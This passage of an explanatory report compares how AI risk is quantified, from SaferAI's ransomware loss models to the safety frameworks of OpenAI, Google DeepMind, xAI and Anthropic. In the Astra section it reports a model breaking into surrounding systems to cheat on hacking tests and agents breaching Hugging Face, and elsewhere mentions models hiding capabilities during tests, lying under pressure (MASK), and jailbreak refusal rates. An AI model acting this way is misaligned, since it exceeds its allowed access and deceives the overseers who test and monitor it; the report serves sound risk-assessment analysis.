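Even these figures are uncertain. Sources put the average ransom payment between about $550,000 and $3.9 million. Two found that about 30% of victims pay, while another found that at least 56% do. Murray and colleagues chose $550,000 and 30%, then checked the result against total ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the people in their ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check would probably have revealed a tenfold error in the ransom figures, but not a twofold one.

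### From test scores to attacks

The hardest step is estimating how much a model with a given test score would help a real attacker. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that tried to do this using five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest of the five and five and a half hours on the hardest.

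For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would successfully create and deploy malware. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with a small group and revised it. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study.

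The experts put the chance at 30–35% with models from early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Of the twenty people invited, seven finished, and the organisers excluded two of those for misreading the question, so the results come from five people.

Those five experts' estimates were also less independent than they look, because discussion had turned them into something closer to two opinions. On the fourth exercise, three experts in one group began with estimates between 40% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60%. The two in the other group began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The second thought that the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about building real malware. More hacking exercises of the same kind would not settle which group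 was right.

For the larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. These nine worked only on the ransomware model for smaller companies. Estimating ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have taken 50 estimates per expert, but the team skipped factors that were already at 85% or more without AI. Each estimate had a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. Experts who set their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident than those asked for a fixed range. The experts answered again after a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

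The process takes weeks or months, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. The team wrote biographies of five invented experts and asked the model to answer as each one. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

The evidence linking tests to harm is weak for some factors. The team had no suitable test of how well a model manipulates people or negotiates a ransom. It based the ransom estimates on Cybench, partly because that benchmark includes cryptography exercises, but it conceded that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either of the tests it used.

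### How the uncertainties combine

A computer then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It randomly draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values together and records the result. After many thousands of draws, the results form a distribution of possible losses.

The width of that distribution depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Suppose that each of the four factors in the $48 million example could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size add up to twice one of them, because $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If all four go the same way, they add up to four times one of them:

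$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9 \qquad\qquad 3^{4} = 81$$

The table assumes that each factor of three is a 90% range and that the uncertainty is lognormal, as in the reactor example.

| Errors in the four factors | 90% range for yearly losses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $5.3 million to $432 million | $117 million |
| All in the same direction | $0.6 million to $3.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

The best guess is $48 million in both rows, but the mean is almost 15 times higher in the second. A developer with a limit of $1 billion in expected losses would therefore be within or over that limit depending on an assumption it can't check by testing its model.

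Errors in the estimates for different factors are likely to be related. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every factor. SaferAI accounts for this by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert, so that one expert's pessimism carries through to every factor. Real attackers also respond to success, so a higher success rate should attract more groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled this effect.

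These are the results for the ransomware scenario with simulated experts:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Its most likely value, $103 million, is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher mean, while the $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, so the fact that they are almost equal does not show that AI adds nothing. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second row is probably the better guide to the present.

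The estimates also depend on whether the experts are human or simulated. For the same scenario, the human experts estimated much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of 2025 increased the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to reduce it. Part of that reduction is an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower ranges than the baseline did, which removed the extreme values and lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the results can help compare risks and set priorities.

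### Updating the estimate

SaferAI stores each of its models as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to monitor how close a model is to a risk threshold, with phishing as its case study. In one experiment it cites, people clicked on 54% of fraudulent emails from an automated AI system, the same rate as for emails by human experts, and on 12% of traditional fraudulent emails.

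Here is how a two-node network might use those rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can write emails of expert quality. The expected click rate is then

$$0.2 \times 54\% + 0.8 \times 12\% = 20.4\%$$

The model now passes a test that expert-quality models pass 90% of the time and others 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

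$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

and the expected click rate rises to 30%. (The click rates are real, and the other numbers are invented.) A full network would carry this change on to the number of successful attacks and the losses.

An analyst can also run the network backwards, by assuming that losses have passed the limit and checking which causes become more likely. New test results only change the numbers in the network, so if criminals invent a new kind of attack, someone has to redraw the network itself.

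*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a coarser alternative. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, which suit rough inputs better than exact figures do. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 1% and 2%, the result is 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

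### Biological attacks

Cyber experts can consult decades of incident records. Anterola and colleagues point out that nothing similar exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. They want panels to include biological weapons experts, people who work on defences, and specialists who can interpret AI test results.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had strong safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

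A survey like this gives only a final answer, whereas a risk model needs evidence about the steps in between. Hong and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks related to producing a virus, a difference that was not statistically significant.

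The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 5%, a trial would detect a doubling of that rate only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

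A risk model's estimate depends heavily on how the model uses this result. If a plot depended on five such tasks and AI helped equally with each, the chance of success would rise by a factor of $1.4^5$, or about 5.4. At the ends of the range, the factor would be 0.22 or 123. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making such a plot much less likely to succeed or over a hundred times more likely, although the low completion rate in the AI group makes the highest values less plausible.

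The trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who might gain more or less from it than novices do. A risk model would need separate estimates of the effect on biologists and of how many people would attempt an attack.

### An estimate compared with a borrowed limit

SaferAI's results are in dollars, while most limits from other industries count deaths, so the epidemic survey is easier to compare. The British line for large accidents, extended at its neutral slope, allows an event that kills 100,000 or more people once in 10 million years:

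$$F(100{,}000) = \frac{0.01}{100{,}000} = 10^{-7}\text{ per year}$$

The survey's median rises by 1.2 percentage points when AI reaches the expert level, an increase 120,000 times the limit. With the safeguards, the increase is still 0.1 points, or 10,000 times the limit.

The survey's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing the conclusion, so rough estimates can be good enough when a risk is far from the limit. The limit is more doubtful than the estimate, because HSE set it for a single industrial site and the experts' estimate of the risk without AI is already 30,000 times higher than the limit.

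The result is different under the common limit on individual risk, which at 1 in a million a year would allow 8,200 deaths a year across the world population. An added 1.2% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, well below the limit. If such an epidemic killed a million people on average, the expected deaths would be 12,000 a year, above the limit. The survey question covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the risk exceeds the limit.

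### Objections to the models

A risk model describes attackers and defenders at one moment, but their behaviour changes. For example, one ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it now increasingly just steals it. SaferAI's models also leave out improvements in defence, which could make the estimates too high. SaferAI reasons that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack as well, which makes the estimates too low. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero.

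Murray and colleagues reply that they consider only the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the total. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but less reassuring for catastrophes, where a single new kind of attack could account for most of the harm. Their experts also estimate average losses, which can miss rare disasters, so the team recommends modelling extreme events separately.

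A second objection is that nobody can check the estimates against a record. The modellers answer that numbers at least make checking possible. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten, and consistent yearly figures show no increase, something in the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good answer for ransomware, which causes losses every year. It is a poor one for epidemics, because twenty years without a human-caused epidemic of the size in the survey would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.3% (a 94% chance) or 1.5% (a 74% chance).

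Critics also worry about false precision. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says analysts should give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. SaferAI's estimate for the models of 2025 would fail that test because its range spans a factor of about 200. Its estimate for the stronger model would narrowly pass at a factor of 96, although nobody had seen such a model when the team made the estimate. A narrow range can mean that the experts, or the language model imitating them, understated the uncertainty.

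The modellers respond by publishing the whole distribution and every assumption behind it, so that critics can find the exact number they dispute. They also run sensitivity tests to see which inputs matter most. In SaferAI's models, all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so learning more about any one of them would help only a little. In the $48 million example, perfect knowledge of one factor would reduce the error from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7, assuming the factors' errors are independent.

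Developers also have a reason to prefer low estimates, and a model with many inputs offers many places to shade them. If a company lowered each of four factors by 25%, a change well within the experts' disagreement, the total would fall by 68%:

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

Publishing the assumptions helps outsiders notice this, but each small change may look defensible by itself. A company could also choose its experts, or rerun a simulated panel until it got the answer it wanted. The NRC looks for alternative assumptions that make the result worse. Doing the same here would be a useful safeguard, particularly if someone outside the company chose the assumptions.

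### How accurate are the experts?

There is very little direct evidence on how accurate these forecasts are. Earlier research found that the procedure of estimating, discussing and revising improves people's answers, but mostly on questions whose answers researchers could later check. Nobody yet knows how much a model with a given Cybench score actually helps a criminal group succeed.

Murray and colleagues therefore used a weaker test, which checked whether experts who disagreed with the rest of the panel also gave wider ranges. A perfect match would score 1. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some of them took little account of the disagreement. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

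The team also tested one of its reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with their justifications. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would have a 5% chance of catching all three. Spotting a planted mistake is also easier than supplying the right number.

Tests of the simulated experts have a similar weakness. SaferAI found that they gave consistent answers and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but the accuracy of those human experts is unknown, so the agreement does not show that the estimates are right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some specialists at a workshop worried that language models had not been validated for this purpose. Many still wanted to test them, because few people understand both AI and the relevant dangers. ForecastBench,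 which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

Bigger panels would help with some of these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various harms from AI would be over five years. A panel of that size reduces the influence of any one person's mistake, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

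Most experts in the epidemic survey made the same mistake. They did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but tests showed that at least one model had already done so by the time the survey came out in 2025. Their 1.5% estimate of the risk once AI reached that level could still be right, since it depends on different knowledge. But they had offered it as the risk in a hypothetical future, and its condition had already been met.

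## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI: limits set on capabilities and test scores

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI test what a model can do or how it behaves, and they add safeguards or hold the model back when a result crosses a limit. They do not decide whether to release it by estimating the expected harm and comparing that estimate with a limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describe their limits mainly in words. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has set some of its limits as scores on particular tests.

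### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) has since published a companion document for the California and EU rules, but still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

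OpenAI's bar is far higher than the 50 victims or $1 billion in California's law. OpenAI says a high bar lets it give the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. It does not explain why it set the bar at thousands of victims rather than hundreds. Its definition, like California's figures, does not account for how likely the harm is.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must plausibly lead to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, must not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI based these conditions partly on Meta's framework, an example of AI companies copying one another as regulators do. OpenAI therefore doesn't closely track dangers that nobody can measure yet, but it puts some of them,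 such as a model's ability to hide what it can do during a test, on a second list for further research.

Three capabilities meet all five conditions, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A capability at the Critical threshold creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

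| Capability and level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Terrorist attacks become significantly more likely and frequent |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Millions could die, with few defences available |
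| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Attackers could gain an advantage over defenders |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Break into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | One attacker could cause a catastrophe through military or industrial systems |
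| Self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | AI progress may be starting to accelerate |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | New risks could appear faster than people can control them |

These reasons cover how each capability could lead to severe harm, but not how likely that is. They resemble the first stage of aircraft certification, in which a manufacturer lists possible failures and their effects but not yet their rates. A reader cannot tell whether help for novices becomes "meaningful" when it adds 1% to the yearly chance of an attack or 0.001%.

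OpenAI handles uncertainty mostly through the way it tests. It gives the model the best available tools, uses a version that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what people might get the model to do later. For its automated tests, it decides in advance which scores indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and can ask for tests by experts. The EU Code requires signatories to leave a margin, but OpenAI's framework does not list the scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how wide OpenAI's margin is.

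The same group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's previous limit was also stated in words rather than numbers, but it sounded firmer. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It dropped the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying it had not used those levels in carrying out the work.

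### The Astra decision

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached only High. The company was also dealing with an accident that did not involve Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

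*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes how the company responded. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also monitored all use of Astra with tools from August 7, when it decided that Astra might be Critical. Such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

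OpenAI therefore began to act on the possibility that Astra was Critical before it had reached a firm conclusion. Similarly, when the likelihood of an accident is too uncertain, the British safety regulator assumes that the accident will happen.

The firm conclusion came on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
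- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

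OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

The experts' tests are the best evidence because they closely match the first condition. A perfect score on known flaws is much weaker evidence about unknown ones. But the experts' results cover one browser and one operating system, while the condition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it chose the more cautious conclusion. A company that wanted to avoid the finding could have argued that two systems are not "many".

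### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and that it could release the model. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and it planned to widen access for defenders later. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and set up monitors that stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these precautions may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

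When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

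Other safeguards might still catch the attacker, so this is not the chance of a successful attack. But it shows that 91.5% means little without a target to compare it with. OpenAI's framework requires the company to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the announcement does not give one for refusals. OpenAI left further details to a later document, the model's system card.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this result depends on the number of tests, since no attempts in 100 independent tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

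The framework did not specify in advance which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Its two announcements describe many safeguards but do not set out such a standard. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework, but its September announcement still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the existing version.

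The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and restrict access to it. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were sufficient only after it knew which model it wanted to release. Setting the criteria at the start, as ISO recommends, would have avoided this.

### Safety cases as an aspiration

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because AI systems develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

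According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), the guidelines also now require someone other than the author of the safety case to write a dissenting report, looking for flaws and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

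A dissenting report is a sensible precaution because it is hard to reach high confidence in even a small safety case. However, the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI. The company began to bring in outsiders in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors can tell OpenAI that a safeguard is weaker than the company thinks, but the announcement does not list deciding how much risk is acceptable among their tasks.

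### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* on critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, these are levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's capability level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood and severity, so this wording is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's wording is. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for the harm, so testers still have to judge when a model has reached the level.

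Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical level, at a point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The size of such a margin should depend on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose the critical level is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Scores rise by up to 8 percentage points a month, the company tests every three months, and a result may be 6 points too low. (These numbers are invented.) The alert threshold should then be no higher than

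$$50 - (3 \times 8) - 6 = 20\%$$

If progress doubled to 16 points a month, the same formula would give an alert threshold of −4%, so even a model that failed every task could reach the critical level before the next test. The company would have to test more often, and with monthly tests the threshold could be 28%. An outsider who knew these inputs could check whether the margin was wide enough.

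The margin protects only against reaching the critical level unnoticed. If that level is set too high, a model can cause severe harm without reaching it, and a wide margin only partly fixes this.

### xAI's numerical cut-offs

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, in its August 2025 version, contains more definite numbers. To release a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

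The MASK benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures whether a model lies under pressure. The testers ask a neutral question to find out what the model believes. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and count how often it contradicts that belief.

Outsiders can check both cut-offs, which is an advantage over terms like "meaningful" or "severe". But xAI did not derive either number from an acceptable level of harm. A limit of 1 in 2 allows a model to lie in 49% of the test situations. To connect that score to a loss of control, someone would need to estimate whether the model would also lie to the people supervising it, whether they would notice, and what it could do if they did not.

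The connection is easier to make for restricted requests. Suppose that 2,000 people a year ask for help with a weapon and that 1 in 100 of them could act on a useful answer. (These numbers are also invented.) If the model answers 1 in 20 requests, the expected number of capable people who get help is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 1 \text{ per year}$$

With a cut-off of 1 in 200, it would be one every ten years. xAI could then have explained why it considered one a year tolerable, or chosen a stricter limit. The calculation assumes that each person asks once and that the test requests resemble real attackers' requests. Both assumptions are doubtful, but critics could examine and dispute them, which they can't do when given only the figure "1 in 20".

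### The industry's case for capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google. In papers published in 2025, including *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, it defends capability thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can test what its model can do before release. To estimate the risk, the developer would also have to know who might misuse the model, how hard they would try and how well others could defend themselves. Methods for assessing these factors are still unreliable.

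The evidence on risk models supports the second half of this argument. The top of the range in SaferAI's estimate of ransomware losses is 200 times the bottom, and its human and simulated experts disagreed widely. A company that stopped a release whenever such an estimate exceeded a limit would sometimes be basing that decision on little more than the choice of experts.

Capabilities are easier to measure than risks, but the developer still has to decide which tests matter and how to interpret the results. OpenAI treats its test results only as a lower bound on a model's abilities. For Astra, it had to replace a contaminated test and then rely on experts' judgement.

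A capability threshold also rests on an unstated judgement about how likely harm is. Suppose two companies allow release without extra safeguards up to the same level of hacking ability. The first believes that a model just below that level has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the second believes the chance is 1 in 10,000. The first company is accepting 10 expected deaths a year and the second 0.1, but their frameworks could be identical.

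The same threshold can also imply different risks at different companies or at different times. If one company sells its model to 1,000 vetted customers and another to a billion anonymous users, many more criminals can reach the second model. If hospitals improve their defences, an old threshold may become unnecessarily strict. A developer that had written down how likely it thought harm was would know when to move the threshold.

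A limit stated as a number can hide this judgement as well as one stated in words. If a developer reports that a model scored 43% against a limit of 50%, it has measured a stand-in for the danger, and the seven-point margin has no known size in terms of harm. Readers may think that the developer has measured the danger itself. American nuclear regulators could discover that their proposed limit on a "large release" did not match their safety goals because they had stated the goals separately. A company that publishes only the test score has stated no goal, so no one can make that comparison.

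Unreliable estimates are therefore a good reason to use capability thresholds to trigger action, but a much weaker reason to leave the accepted risk unstated. A developer could publish a rough range for the likelihood it had in mind and still base its decisions on tests, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

### Twelve frameworks graded on 65 criteria

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues shows how common these gaps were. They scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

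Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any company on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other ways to treat risk | 21% | 54% |
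| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. Copying would help most with governance, where some companies already had good arrangements. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

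Copying each other would help companies least with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes defining a risk tolerance. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, so none had a good model for the others to follow. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

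The criteria call for a stated risk tolerance and for the paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues proposed, one for danger and one for protection. OpenAI's announcement about Astra includes a danger threshold and measurements of the protection, but not the required level of protection or a risk tolerance.

Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A capability threshold cannot make up for this, because a company can only set one for a danger it has already thought of.

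Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. A company could therefore gain credit for a measurable cut-off that it had chosen badly. The standard is also not neutral, since it comes from SaferAI, where the graders worked. A company that manages risk well but differently from the standard could lose marks. The percentages also do not measure safety. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its models are four times as safe as Cohere's, which may be less capable and so need fewer precautions.

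## Anthropic: risk levels stated in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received the highest score from Stelling and colleagues. It rewrote its safety framework two months after they published their grades. The old framework tied fixed safeguards to each level of capability. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months in which it rates its main risks in words such as "very low" and "low" and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

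### From safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, each level matched a set of capabilities with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not implement the safeguards before a model reached the next level.

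The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how Anthropic removed the fixed requirements. The early policy had a sixfold buffer between current models and the capability thresholds. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Immature testing is a good reason to doubt the factor of six, but it is also a reason to want a wide margin. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the margin has shrunk.

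Version 3 followed in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

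The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry mostly call for a "strong argument". For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but says it cannot commit to following all the recommendations alone. It also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would like outside bodies to decide, but judges its own arguments until such bodies exist.

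The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

### What a Risk Report contains

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic requires each report to include:

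- the threat models, meaning the specific ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and how Anthropic chose them
- the evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards and how well they work
- the residual risk from each threat, and an overall assessment
- a "risk-benefit determination", which states whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

The first report under this policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, said in one sentence that the risks were low, so the company's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping it in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. A later section describes these activities, which include making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. In the British example of the chemical plant, the risk and the cost of the safeguard were both in pounds, so anyone could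 work out how much more dangerous the plant would have to be before the company had to pay. Nobody can make that calculation when the risk is described as "low" and the benefit as "potentially beneficial activities".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy names no level of risk that would oblige them to stop. If Anthropic judged the risk "high" and relied on comparisons with its rivals, it would have to give more explanation, but it could still conclude that the benefits justified the risk. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations where it has not committed to one.

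### From "very low" to "low"

The February report gave four verdicts:

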